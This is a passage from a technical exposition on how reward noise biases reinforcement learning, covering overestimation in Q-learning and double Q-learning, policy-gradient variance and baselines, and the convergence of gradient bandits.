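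The experiment consisted of 10,000 runs of Q-learning with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a step size of 0.1 and no discounting. Random exploration alone sends the learner left in 5% of episodes. Early in training, Q-learning went left much more often than right. In the long run it still went left about 5% more often than optimal, or in roughly one episode in ten if the 5% is in percentage points.

The early preference for going left comes partly from the starting estimates, which are all 0. Until the learner has tried every action in B, at least one estimate there is still 0, so the maximum can't fall below 0, which is the reward for going right.

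The bias fades in tabular Q-learning if the step sizes shrink as the convergence theorem requires, because each estimate averages over more and more rewards. Suppose B has ten actions and the learner has tried each of them $n$ times. The highest of the ten average rewards is about $-0.1 + 1.54/\sqrt n$. After ten tries of each action, it is about 0.39. It falls below 0 only after about 237 tries of each action, or about 2,400 visits to B.

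With a constant step size of 0.1, each estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.23. If the learner tried the ten actions equally often, the highest estimate would continue to average about +0.25, so going left would keep looking better. Sutton and Barto's learner recovers because it mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. If that estimate is too high, the next rewards lower it.

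### More actions, more noise

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, made the first calculation of the bias. They assumed $k$ equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors, spread uniformly between $-w$ and $w$. On average, $k$ random points divide this interval into $k+1$ gaps of length $2w/(k+1)$, and the highest point lies one gap below the top. The expected maximum is therefore

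$$b = w - \frac{2w}{k+1} = w\,\frac{k-1}{k+1}.$$

The bias is $w/3$ with two actions and $2w/3$ with five. The target includes this bias multiplied by the discount factor.

For normal reward noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the bias after $n$ tries of each action is $\sigma/\sqrt n$ times the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws, which is 0.56 for two actions, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Doubling the noise doubles the bias, and it takes four times as many tries to undo that. The number of actions matters less, since the expected maximum grows only like $\sqrt{2\log k}$. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, proved a lower bound of the same form,

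$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\pi\log 2}}\;\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\log k}}{\sqrt n},$$

which equals the exact value for two actions and is about a third too low for ten.

These formulas describe the worst case, in which all the actions are equally good. If one action is so much better that its estimate is always highest, there is no bias. Thrun and Schwartz expected large biases in navigation, where many small movements lead to equally good places, and smaller ones in games, where few moves are good.

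Döring and colleagues point out that overestimation also does no harm if it raises every estimate equally, because the ranking stays the same. It leads to mistakes when one option has noisier consequences than another, or more actions to choose from later. In Sutton and Barto's example, going left has noisier consequences than going right and offers more actions afterward.

### How the bias reaches earlier states

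Q-learning bootstraps, which means it updates one estimate towards another. An overestimate at $s'$ therefore raises the estimate for the state before it, then the one before that. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes this as a positive feedback loop.

Thrun and Schwartz worked this out for a path to a goal that pays 1. If every step back adds a bias $b$ and then applies the discount, the overestimate $i$ steps from the goal is

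$$b\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^i),$$

which approaches $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$. That is $19b$ for a discount of 0.95 and $99b$ for 0.99. Correct values rise towards the goal, but the accumulated bias is largest far away from it, so it can reverse their order. One step before the goal, the estimate is $\gamma(1+b)$, which exceeds the goal's own value of 1 if $\gamma > 1/(1+b)$. Thrun and Schwartz expect Q-learning to fail above that limit. With five actions and $w = 0.1$, the limit is 0.9375.

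In their simulations, a robot had to steer past an obstacle to a goal. Learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98 with the best of their methods for approximating Q-values. One of the less successful methods often produced estimates that exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible return was 1.

The errors in their analysis come from approximating the Q-values, whereas reward noise enters the maximum less directly. When an action earns a noisy reward, the noise is outside the maximum in that action's update and averages out. It enters the maximum only through the estimates for $s'$, which earlier noisy rewards have shifted. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) added fresh zero-mean normal noise directly to the Q-values inside the target's maximum, and Q-learning converged to values above the optimal ones. Averaging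 over many updates didn't help, because the average of the maxima was itself too high.

In roulette, reward noise alone causes Q-learning to overestimate severely. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, gave a learner 170 one-dollar bets and the option of leaving the table for a reward of \$0. Almost every bet loses about 5 cents on average. He updated all 171 estimates each round, with a discount of 0.95. After 100,000 rounds with a step size of $1/n$, Q-learning valued every bet at between \$22.63 and \$22.67, so it would have kept gambling.

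By then the noise in each bet's average reward is tiny, but the early overestimates persist. Every bet leads back to the same table, so an error $e$ shared by all the bets adds $\gamma e$ to each of their targets. An update with step $1/n$ therefore removes only the fraction $(1-\gamma)/n$ of the error, which shrinks like $n^{-0.05}$. Halving it takes about a million times as many rounds. When van Hasselt used the larger step $1/n^{0.8}$, the estimates after 100,000 rounds were still about \$9.60.

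### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt's remedy is to choose the best action with one set of rewards and estimate its value with another. Double Q-learning keeps two tables, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, and repeats these steps:

1. The learner picks an action using both tables, for example by $\varepsilon$-greedy choice on their average, and observes the reward $r$ and next state $s'$.
2. It flips a coin to decide which table to update.
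3. If the coin selects $Q^A$, it finds the action $a^*$ with the highest value in $Q^A(s',\cdot)$.
4. It moves $Q^A(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma\,Q^B(s',a^*)$.
5. If the coin selects $Q^B$, it does the same with the tables swapped.

An action may have the highest estimate in $Q^A$ because of lucky rewards, but $Q^B$ was not updated with those rewards, so it gives a fairer estimate of the action's value. Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to the optimal Q-values under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning.

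Double Q-learning can underestimate the maximum value instead. If the action with the highest estimate in $Q^A$ is not the best one, $Q^B$ gives an unbiased estimate of a lower value. No action is worth more than the best one, so nothing offsets this error. For example, if two actions are worth 0.1 and 0, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2 when it uses all the data, the ordinary maximum averages 0.17. Splitting the data between two tables raises each estimate's standard error to 0.28, and the worse action has the higher estimate in the first table about 40% of the time. The double estimate then averages 0.06.

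If all the actions are equally good, none of them can be the wrong choice, so the double estimate has no bias. Sutton and Barto's example meets this condition, which makes it a favourable test for double Q-learning, and they found the method essentially unaffected. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) reran the example and found that the learner still went left slightly more than 5% of the time after convergence, which the paper calls a remaining positive bias. But with a constant step size, even an unbiased estimate of the true value, −0.1, would sometimes rise above 0 and send the learner left.

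In roulette, double Q-learning converged much more quickly than Q-learning and showed no significant underestimation. Van Hasselt also tested it in a small grid world where each step gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random. It collected much more reward than Q-learning, although after 10,000 steps its value estimate for the starting state was hardly closer to the true value than Q-learning's. Its errors apparently distorted the ranking of the actions less.

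### Adding noise to the target

*Symmetric Q-learning* (Omura, Osa and colleagues, 2024) addresses the shape of the errors rather than their average. Deep reinforcement learning usually fits a value network by least squares, which is the maximum-likelihood method if Bellman errors, the differences between targets and estimates, follow a normal distribution. Taking a maximum can skew the distribution of these errors. The method therefore adds synthetic zero-mean noise to the target, with a distribution that mirrors that of the errors. If $\delta$ is a Bellman error and $\delta'$ is an independent draw from the same distribution, then $\delta - \delta'$ is symmetric around zero.

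Their program fits a mixture of ten normal distributions to the negatives of recent errors, shifts the mixture's mean to zero and draws fresh noise from it for each update. Like reward noise, this noise raises the expected squared error but leaves the best fit unchanged, so it can't remove an overestimate already in the target.

They tested the method on five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with five runs per task. They mainly compared it with REDQ, an algorithm that trains several value networks, called critics, and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in its target. The table gives the number of environment steps needed to reach a set return, and the final return with its standard error.

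| Task (set return) | Steps, REDQ | Steps, with noise | Final return, REDQ | Final return, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (5000) | 255,000 | 172,000 | 4606 ± 734 | 5252 ± 177 |
| Walker2d (3500) | 141,000 | 77,000 | 4587 ± 215 | 4836 ± 131 |
| Hopper (3000) | 46,000 | 34,000 | 3529 ± 35 | 3428 ± 67 |
| Ant (5000) | 153,000 | 101,000 | 5464 ± 352 | 5951 ± 113 |
| HalfCheetah (8000) | 196,000 | 131,000 | 9138 ± 802 | 9865 ± 163 |

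The version with noise needed 26% to 45% fewer steps. The final returns differed by less than 1.5 standard errors of the difference on every task, so the results support faster learning but not a better final policy.

The comparison with REDQ isn't entirely equal. According to the appendix to *Symmetric Q-learning*, the version with noise used 20 critics while REDQ used its default of 10, and Omura and colleagues tuned how often to refit the noise for each task. When they gave REDQ 20 critics, it improved on Humanoid and Walker2d, so part of the noise version's advantage on those two tasks may come from the extra critics. REDQ did no better with 20 critics on the other three tasks.

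The explanation is also less convincing than the results, and the noise may help for some other reason. Noise that exactly mirrors the errors doubles their variance, and in ordinary regression the precision of a least-squares fit depends on that variance, not on the skew. Omura and colleagues acknowledge the added variance and used more critics because of it. They also found that the errors on Humanoid and HalfCheetah were skewed towards low values, whereas taking a maximum should produce a long tail of high ones.

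### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

No estimator of the highest mean is unbiased for all normal distributions, so recent methods try to balance overestimation against underestimation. ADDQ, an algorithm by Döring and colleagues, adjusts this balance for each action. It estimates the whole distribution of returns and compares each action's variance with the average variance across actions in the same state. If the action's variance is more than 1.25 times the average, the target weights the double Q-learning estimate by 0.75 and the ordinary one by 0.25. If it is less than 0.75 times the average, the weights are swapped, and in between they are equal.

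In a grid world with a region of highly random, low rewards, ADDQ had much smaller biases than Q-learning or double Q-learning. On ten Atari games, it never failed completely, while the other two sometimes did. On MuJoCo tasks, it beat both but fell far short of clipped double estimation, which takes the lower of two estimates. The Atari games are essentially deterministic, so those results mostly concern approximation errors. The evidence on random rewards comes from the small problems.

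In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derived separate bounds for overestimates and underestimates, and the bound for underestimates is sharper. Lee calls this indirect evidence, because a difference between upper bounds need not appear in any actual run. Large action sets remain a problem, and *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) proposes a method called action intersection for them.

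### Acting on an estimate and maximising over it

Noise can make an action look worse or better than it is, depending on how the learner uses its value estimates. If the learner uses them to choose actions, it corrects an overestimate by taking the action again, but an underestimate persists because the learner avoids that action. If it updates an earlier state using the maximum of several estimates, the maximum favors those that noise has raised, so the update target is too high on average.

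In van Hasselt's roulette experiment, the learner updated every bet in every round, so its preferences did not affect its data and the only effect was maximisation bias. The bandits in the last section had no later state to maximise over, so they showed only the avoidance of noise. Sutton and Barto's learner is subject to both effects. Maximisation bias makes it favour the left action at first, and acting on its estimates then corrects most of that error.

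The same data can produce both biases at once. In the last section, the learner that never explores had an estimate of the noisy action that averaged −¼. If an earlier action leads to the state where this learner chooses between the safe action and the noisy one, the target for that earlier action contains the larger of 0 and the estimate. This larger value is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages +¼. The true value of both the noisy action and the state is 0. The learner therefore overvalues reaching the state because of the noisy action, but usually takes the safe action once it gets there.

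## How reward noise enters a policy-gradient estimate

In the last two sections, noise caused avoidance and overestimation by making stored value estimates too low or too high. A basic policy-gradient learner stores no value estimates. It adjusts its policy's parameters after each reward, so an error in the reward directly changes the size of the adjustment and can reverse its direction.

### The REINFORCE estimate

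In a bandit, let the policy take action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and let $\mu_a$ be the action's mean reward. The expected reward and its gradient are

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\mu_a, \qquad \nabla J = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a)\,\mu_a.$$

The learner can't compute this gradient because it doesn't know the means. The standard way around this is the REINFORCE estimator, which *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) credits to Williams (1992). It uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, which turns the sum into an average over the actions that the policy itself takes:

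$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

A single action and its reward therefore give an estimate of the gradient. Most implementations also subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward:

$$g = (r-b)\,u_a, \qquad u_a = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a).$$

Moving the parameters along $u_a$ makes action $a$ more likely. The learner does this when the reward exceeds the baseline and moves them the opposite way when the reward is below it. The baseline doesn't change the average of $g$ because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so $\mathbb{E}[u_a] = \sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a) = \nabla\sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = 0$.

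If the learner observes $r + \varepsilon$ instead of $r$, its estimate becomes

$$\tilde g = g + \varepsilon\,u_a.$$

Given the action, $u_a$ is fixed and $\varepsilon$ averages to zero, so the extra term also averages to zero. Positive errors raise the probability of the action just taken, negative errors lower it, and these effects cancel on average.

### The added variance

The errors don't cancel in any single update. The squared estimate is

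$$\tilde g\,\tilde g^\top = \big[(r-b)^2 + 2(r-b)\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2\big]\,u_a u_a^\top.$$

The middle term averages to zero if the error is uncorrelated with the true reward for each action, which always holds when the true reward is constant for each action. Subtracting $\nabla J\,\nabla J^\top$ from both averages then gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde g) = \mathrm{Cov}(g) + \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_a^2\,u_a u_a^\top\big],$$

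where $\sigma_a^2$ is the noise variance for action $a$. Noise on an action matters more if the policy takes that action often, and also if $u_a$ is long, as it is for actions the policy considers unlikely. If the error does correlate with the true reward, the middle term stays. An error that tends to be negative when the true reward is high can even make the estimate less variable.

### Two actions

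Suppose the policy has one parameter and takes the better of two actions with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Then $u$ is $1-p$ for the better action and $-p$ for the worse one. If the mean rewards differ by $\Delta$ and both actions have noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the true gradient is $\Delta\,p(1-p)$. The noise adds a variance of

$$\sigma^2\big[p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2\big] = \sigma^2\,p(1-p).$$

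Dividing the gradient by the standard deviation that the noise adds gives the signal-to-noise ratio of one sample,

$$\frac{\Delta\,p(1-p)}{\sigma\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Averaging $N$ samples multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt N$, so the ratio reaches 1 when $N = \sigma^2/\big(\Delta^2 p(1-p)\big)$. With a gap of 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 1, this takes 400 samples at $p = 0.5$ and about 10,100 at $p = 0.01$. At a ratio of 1, the averaged estimate still points towards the worse action about 16% of the time. Taking four times as many samples raises the ratio to 2 and reduces this to about 2%.

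The learner needs many samples at $p = 0.01$ because it rarely takes the better action. Among 10,100 samples, it takes that action only about 101 times, and the average of 101 rewards has a standard error of about 0.1, the size of the gap. At $p = 0.5$, the learner takes each action 200 times, and the difference between the two averages again has a standard error of 0.1. REINFORCE therefore needs as many samples as a direct comparison of the two average rewards would on the same data.

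A learner that could try both actions equally often would avoid the shortage. In *Rates of Convergence of Performance Gradient Estimates Using Function Approximation*, Grudic and Ungar analysed an estimator that samples the value of every action and weights each value by the gradient of that action's probability. In their formula, the noise variance is proportional to the squares of those gradients. For the two actions here, one noisy reward from each gives a variance of $2\sigma^2p^2(1-p)^2$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $\Delta/(\sigma\sqrt2)$ for any policy. Averaging over 200 pairs, or 400 rewards, raises the ratio to 1, even at $p = 0.01$. However, it is difficult to try every action from the same state. In their simulations, Grudic and Ungar ran extra episodes that followed the policy except for one forced action.

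### What a baseline can remove

A well-chosen baseline can remove a great deal of variance. Suppose the better action always pays 1 and the worse one always pays 0. The estimate is $(1-b)(1-p)$ after the better action and $bp$ after the worse one. With $b = 1-p$, both equal $p(1-p)$, the true gradient, so every sample gives exactly the right answer. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, use this bandit to show that a baseline can eliminate the variance completely. With reward noise added, the variance is

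$$p(1-p)\big[(1-p-b)^2 + \sigma^2\big].$$

The baseline appears only in the first term. Choosing $b = 1-p$ still removes that term but leaves $\sigma^2$ unchanged, because the learner must choose the baseline before the error occurs. At $p = 0.5$ with $\sigma = 1$, the variance without a baseline is 0.3125, and the best baseline lowers it only to 0.25.

For a general policy, the baseline that minimises the variance is

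$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\lVert u_a\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert u_a\rVert^2\big]}.$$

This is an average reward that gives more weight to actions with large gradients. Zero-mean noise doesn't change it, since the formula is linear in the reward. The more common baseline is the policy's expected reward, which is $p$ in the example. At $p = 0.01$ this is a poor baseline, because it only reduces the first term in the bracket from 0.98 to 0.96, while $b = 1-p$ reduces it to 0.

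With several states, the baseline can depend on the state, and *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) derives the state-dependent baseline that minimizes variance. Some methods also let the baseline depend on the action and add a correction to keep the estimate unbiased. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) splits the variance into parts due to the choice of state, the choice of action and the rest of the trajectory. Even an ideal action-dependent baseline removes only the part due to the action, which was much smaller than the trajectory part in one task the paper measured. Reward noise belongs to the trajectory part because it remains even when the state and action are fixed.

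Subtracting the same baseline from every action's value can't change Grudic and Ungar's gradient estimate, because the gradients of the action probabilities sum to zero. They nevertheless claim that a baseline reduces the effect of noise, and that subtracting the average value over all $M$ actions lowers the bound on the variance by a factor of $1-1/M$. Their proof adds the variances of the differences as if the differences were independent, although every difference contains the same average. They also report that the baseline reduced the effect of noise in simulations, but that reduction must have another cause.

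### Noise over many steps

In a multi-step task, the plain REINFORCE estimate multiplies the whole return by the sum of the actions' log-probability gradients. An error in any reward therefore affects the update for every action in the episode.

For an undiscounted episode of $T$ steps with independent reward errors, the total error has variance $T\sigma^2$. The gradients $u$ have mean zero given the past, so their sum has a mean squared length of $T\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the figure for one step. The noise then adds a variance of

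$$\sigma^2\kappa\,T^2.$$

An action can't influence rewards that came before it, so the learner can leave those rewards out when it computes that action's term in the gradient estimate. For an episode of $T$ steps, this reduces the number of action-reward pairs in the estimate from $T^2$ to $T(T+1)/2$. With 100 steps, the number falls from 10,000 to 5,050.

The true gradient may also grow with the episode, but this doesn't always improve the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose an episode consists of 100 separate pulls in the two-action bandit. The true gradient and the standard deviation from the noise are both 100 times larger than for one pull, so the ratio is the same. If the learner instead credited each pull with only its own reward, the ratio would be ten times higher.

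*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) gives an upper bound on the total variance for $N$ discounted episodes,

$$\frac{T\kappa R^2(1-\gamma^T)^2}{N(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\kappa$ now bounds the mean squared length of $u$. For long episodes with a discount of 0.99, the factor from adding up the rewards is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 10,000. For independent errors the factor is only about 50, because they partly cancel. The bound has to allow for rewards that all point the same way.

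Larger batches reduce the variance in proportion to $N$ without introducing bias, but they cost more data. A critic, which is a learned estimate $V$ of each state's value, can reduce it without more episodes. The learner replaces the return with

$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

$V(s_t)$ acts as a baseline, and $V(s_{t+1})$ replaces all the later rewards. Only one reward error enters the update directly, so the variance it contributes is $\sigma^2$ instead of about $50\sigma^2$ at a discount of 0.99. Errors in later rewards still affect the critic's training, but they average out over many visits.

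This bootstrapping introduces bias, because an error in $V(s_{t+1})$ can change the average direction of the update, whereas an error in $V(s_t)$ only makes the baseline worse. Generalised advantage estimation is a compromise that combines these one-step terms, giving the term $k$ steps ahead a weight of $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, the direct noise variance is about $8.7\sigma^2$.

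### Many cheap rewards or a few accurate ones

Since averaging reduces noise, a learner may do better with many noisy rewards than with a few accurate ones. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, study this choice for policies that learn from simulated episodes, where a learned model predicts what happens and another model supplies the rewards. They prove that independent zero-mean reward noise leaves the REINFORCE estimate unbiased and adds at most a variance term that shrinks with the number of episodes. For a fixed budget, they reduce the choice to minimising over one number, how much to spend scoring each episode.

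The two-action bandit shows what the choice depends on. If a reward costs $c$, a budget $B$ buys $B/c$ of them, and the variance of the averaged estimate is proportional to

$$c\,(v + \sigma^2),$$

where $v$ is the clean part, $(1-p-b)^2$ in the example with rewards 1 and 0. Suppose a cheap grader costs 1 per reward and has a noise standard deviation of 2, while an accurate grader costs 10 and has a standard deviation of 0.5. With the best baseline, $v = 0$, and the accurate grader wins by 2.5 to 4. With no baseline and $p$ close to 0, $v$ is about 1, and the cheap grader wins by 5 to 12.5. Accuracy is worth paying for only when the reward noise is a large part of the total variance.

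This reasoning holds only if the noise is resampled each time. Timor and colleagues prove separately that a systematic reward error can bias the gradient, and that averaging over more episodes doesn't remove this bias. Fixed errors in a learned reward model are systematic in this sense.

### Replacing the reward with a learned mean

None of these methods reduces the noise in an individual reward. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do so by training an extra network $\hat R$ to predict the reward and using its prediction in place of the observed one. The network minimises the squared prediction error,

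$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_t - \hat R(s_t))^2\big],$$

so with enough data and suitable inputs it approaches the mean reward. The critic then learns from $\hat R(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$.

The reduction in variance is easiest to calculate when $\hat R$ is a table of averages. The average of $n$ observed rewards for the same state, action and next state has variance $\sigma^2/n$ instead of $\sigma^2$. Romoff and colleagues show that the critic's target also varies less, provided the reward isn't strongly negatively correlated with the value of the next state. They tested this on a chain of five states in which each reward appeared with probability one half and was otherwise 0. Over the first 100 episodes, the learned values were more accurate with reward estimation, even at high learning rates.

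Their main experiments used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, on four simulated robots. They added normally distributed noise to every reward and trained for a million steps with ten random seeds. They compared their method with the better of two alternatives, ordinary PPO and a version whose value network also learned to predict rewards, though the updates didn't use the predictions. The table gives the gain in reward over that alternative, as a percentage of the alternative's lead over a random policy.

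| Robot | No noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −8 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 33 |
| Walker2d | −8 | 64 | 159 | 178 | 151 |
| Reacher | −2 | 10 | 17 | 31 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | −13 | 39 | 115 | 140 | 494 |
| Average | −8 | 29 | 74 | 90 | 176 |

Reward estimation improved performance on every robot at every nonzero noise level, but reduced it by 7.63% on average when there was no noise. The high-noise averages are less informative than they look, partly because HalfCheetah raises the average gain at σ = 0.4 from about 70% to 176%. The percentages also grow when noise brings the alternative close to random behaviour, because the gain is divided by the alternative's lower performance.

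Romoff and colleagues also replaced rewards at random, either with a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 or with zero. These errors don't have mean zero. If the replacement probability is $q$, both methods shrink the mean reward to $1-q$ times its true value, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With uniform replacements, the average gain rose from 84% at $q = 0.1$ to 557% at $q = 0.4$, though the latter falls to about 62% without HalfCheetah. With zeros, there was little or no average gain until they replaced 90% of the rewards. They suggest that the reward network had trouble learning from data in which almost every reward was zero.

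Reward estimation also lowered the measured variance of the critic's targets, by an average of 59.7% with normal noise, 76.7% with uniform replacements and 62.5% with zeros. On Atari games, with the A2C algorithm and three seeds, the pattern was similar but more erratic. Without noise, reward estimation did worse on five of six games. With normal noise, its gain on Pong was −2% at σ = 0.2, 1,883% at σ = 0.3 and 32% at σ = 0.4.

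### The bias of a learned reward

The losses without noise show that the prediction network makes errors of its own, some of which come from the choice of inputs. Some of the simulated robots receive a penalty for using large forces, and a network given only the state can't link the penalty to the action that caused it. In a bandit, which has only one state, $\hat R(s)$ would give both actions the same reward and the average update would be zero. Adding the action and the next state as inputs avoids this problem but makes the prediction harder to learn. Romoff and colleagues consider the state alone adequate for Atari, where rewards usually arrive several steps after the actions that earned them.

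The error in a learned reward $\hat R$ persists until new data correct it, unlike the error in an observed reward, which is new each time. Reward estimation could therefore make a policy-gradient learner avoid noisy actions, as value learners do. Romoff and colleagues didn't test for this separately.

The method also can't correct errors with a nonzero mean, because the network learns the mean of the observed rewards, including any bias. Wang and colleagues say that relying on unbiased noise limits the applicability of several earlier methods, including this one. They still propose combining it with their own correction, which removes the bias but leaves rewards at least as variable as the true ones.

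### How variance slows learning

A standard bound from optimisation theory, which Chung and colleagues take from Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, connects the variance of an estimate to the speed of learning. It assumes that $J$ is $L$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move. After one step of size $\alpha$ along the estimate $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})] - J(\theta_t) \ge \Big(\alpha - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big)\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2 - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\mathrm{Var}(g).$$

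The first term on the right is the progress the learner would be sure of with the exact gradient. The second is the penalty for variance, and it grows with the square of the step size, so a noisier estimate calls for smaller steps. Choosing $\alpha$ to make the right-hand side as large as possible gives a guaranteed improvement of

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2}{2L}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}(g)/\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2}.$$

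In the two-action bandit with $p = 0.5$, a gap of 0.1 and $\sigma = 1$, the noise makes the ratio $\mathrm{Var}(g)/\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$ equal to 400 for a single sample. Ignoring the smaller variance from the clean rewards, the guaranteed progress per update is 1/401 of what the exact gradient gives. With batches of 400, it is half. Single-sample updates still make about twice as much progress per sample as batches of 400. Batches of 40 make about 9% less progress per sample than single-sample updates but need far fewer updates.

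Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated the ratio exactly for several control problems with clean rewards and found that it typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum. In their examples, learning with exact gradients could reach a nearly deterministic policy, but learning from sampled gradients often failed to converge. Reward noise makes this worse because their policies draw actions from a normal distribution. When that distribution has standard deviation $\tau$, reward noise adds a variance of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ to the gradient for its mean, so narrowing the policy from $\tau = 1$ to $\tau = 0.1$ multiplies the added variance by 100.

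With a constant step size, the guarantee eventually fails because the true gradient shrinks near an optimum, while the variance penalty may not. Reducing the step size restores the guarantee. For REINFORCE in the two-action bandit, Chung and colleagues prove convergence to the better action with any bounded baseline if the rewards are bounded and the step sizes satisfy the same two conditions as in Q-learning. They add that convergence may still be very slow. The bound thus predicts that noise slows learning but doesn't change the policy it converges to, though Chung and colleagues also show that this is not true for some other policy-gradient methods.

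## Whether noise can make a policy gradient settle on a worse action

The bound in the last section implies that noise can slow a policy gradient but can't change where it converges. Recent proofs confirm this for the plain policy gradient in a bandit, although convergence can take longer than any practical run. Natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the action taken, can settle permanently on the wrong action.

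### The gradient bandit

The proofs concern REINFORCE in a bandit with a softmax policy, an algorithm known as the gradient bandit. Each action $a$ has a parameter $\theta(a)$, and the policy takes it with probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}}.$$

After taking action $a_t$ and receiving reward $R_t$, the learner makes the update

$$\theta(a_t) \leftarrow \theta(a_t) + \eta\,\big(1-\pi(a_t)\big)R_t, \qquad \theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) - \eta\,\pi(a)R_t \ \text{ for every other } a,$$

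where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A positive reward makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

The bound in the last section needs $\eta$ to shrink over time because it allows for noise that persists as the gradient fades. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) showed that the noise fades too. When the policy is nearly certain of one action, the factor $1-\pi(a_t)$ is close to 0 for that action, so its rewards hardly move the parameters. The expected reward is also nearly flat there, so random movements lower it only slightly.

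Two actions are enough to see how the two effects balance. Let $p$ be the probability of the better action, $\Delta$ the gap between the mean rewards and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise on both. Leaving out the variance of the clean rewards, the expected change in $p$ per step is, to second order in $\eta$,

$$2\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2\big[\Delta + \eta\sigma^2(1-2p)\big].$$

The same factor, $p^2(1-p)^2$, multiplies both the gap and the noise, so the noise can't outgrow the gap as $p$ approaches 1. The bracket is positive for every $p$ if $\eta < \Delta/\sigma^2$. With a gap of 0.1, the learning rate must be below 0.1 to meet this condition when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and below 0.025 when the standard deviation is 2.

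Mei and colleagues proved convergence to the best action for sufficiently small constant learning rates. Their limit on the learning rate is much stricter than this rough calculation suggests, at about 0.00007 for a four-action problem with a gap of 0.15 between the best two actions.

### Convergence at any constant learning rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Small steps no more*, removed the limit on the learning rate altogether. They assume that rewards stay within fixed bounds and that no two actions have the same mean reward. The probability of the best action then tends to 1, with probability 1, for any constant $\eta$. The proof has four steps:

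1. If the learner takes an action only finitely often, that action's parameter stays bounded. The action's probabilities, added up over all time, then have a finite sum, and this sum limits how far the rewards of other actions can move the parameter.
2. The learner takes at least two actions infinitely often. Suppose it took only action $i$ infinitely often. All the other parameters would be bounded by step 1. So would the parameter of $i$, because the factor $1-\pi(i)$ in its updates is the total probability of the other actions, which has a finite sum. But if every parameter is bounded, every action keeps at least some fixed probability, so the learner would take all of them infinitely often.
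3. The best action is one of those that the learner takes infinitely often. If it weren't, the worst action that the learner keeps taking would eventually earn less than the policy's average, which would keep its parameter from rising without limit. The best action's parameter would also stay bounded, so the ratio of the two probabilities would be bounded as well. This can't happen if the learner takes one action infinitely often and the other only finitely often.
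4. The other actions drop out in order, starting with the worst. Once the policy's average reward stays above an action's mean, that action's parameter falls towards minus infinity, and the same argument then applies to the next worst. Ties would break this ordering.

Reward noise matters in the last two steps of the proof. Each parameter is a sum of expected changes and random deviations, and the proof shows that the deviations add up more slowly than the expected changes.

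The second step depends on how slowly the policy becomes certain. If one of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the learner keeps taking it, the other action's probability falls roughly as $1/(2\eta t)$. These probabilities sum to infinity over time for any $\eta$, so the learner will take the other action again with probability 1.

### Runs that stay stuck for a million steps

The algorithm is certain to find the best action in the limit, but it can take a very long time. Mei, Dai and colleagues tested it on four actions with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They ran it ten times at each of four learning rates, for a million steps each. With $\eta = 1$ and $\eta = 10$, every run quickly found the best action. With $\eta = 100$, one of the ten runs was still far from optimal at the end, as were three of the ten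 with $\eta = 1000$. The successful runs at these two higher rates ended much closer to the optimum than the runs at the lower rates.

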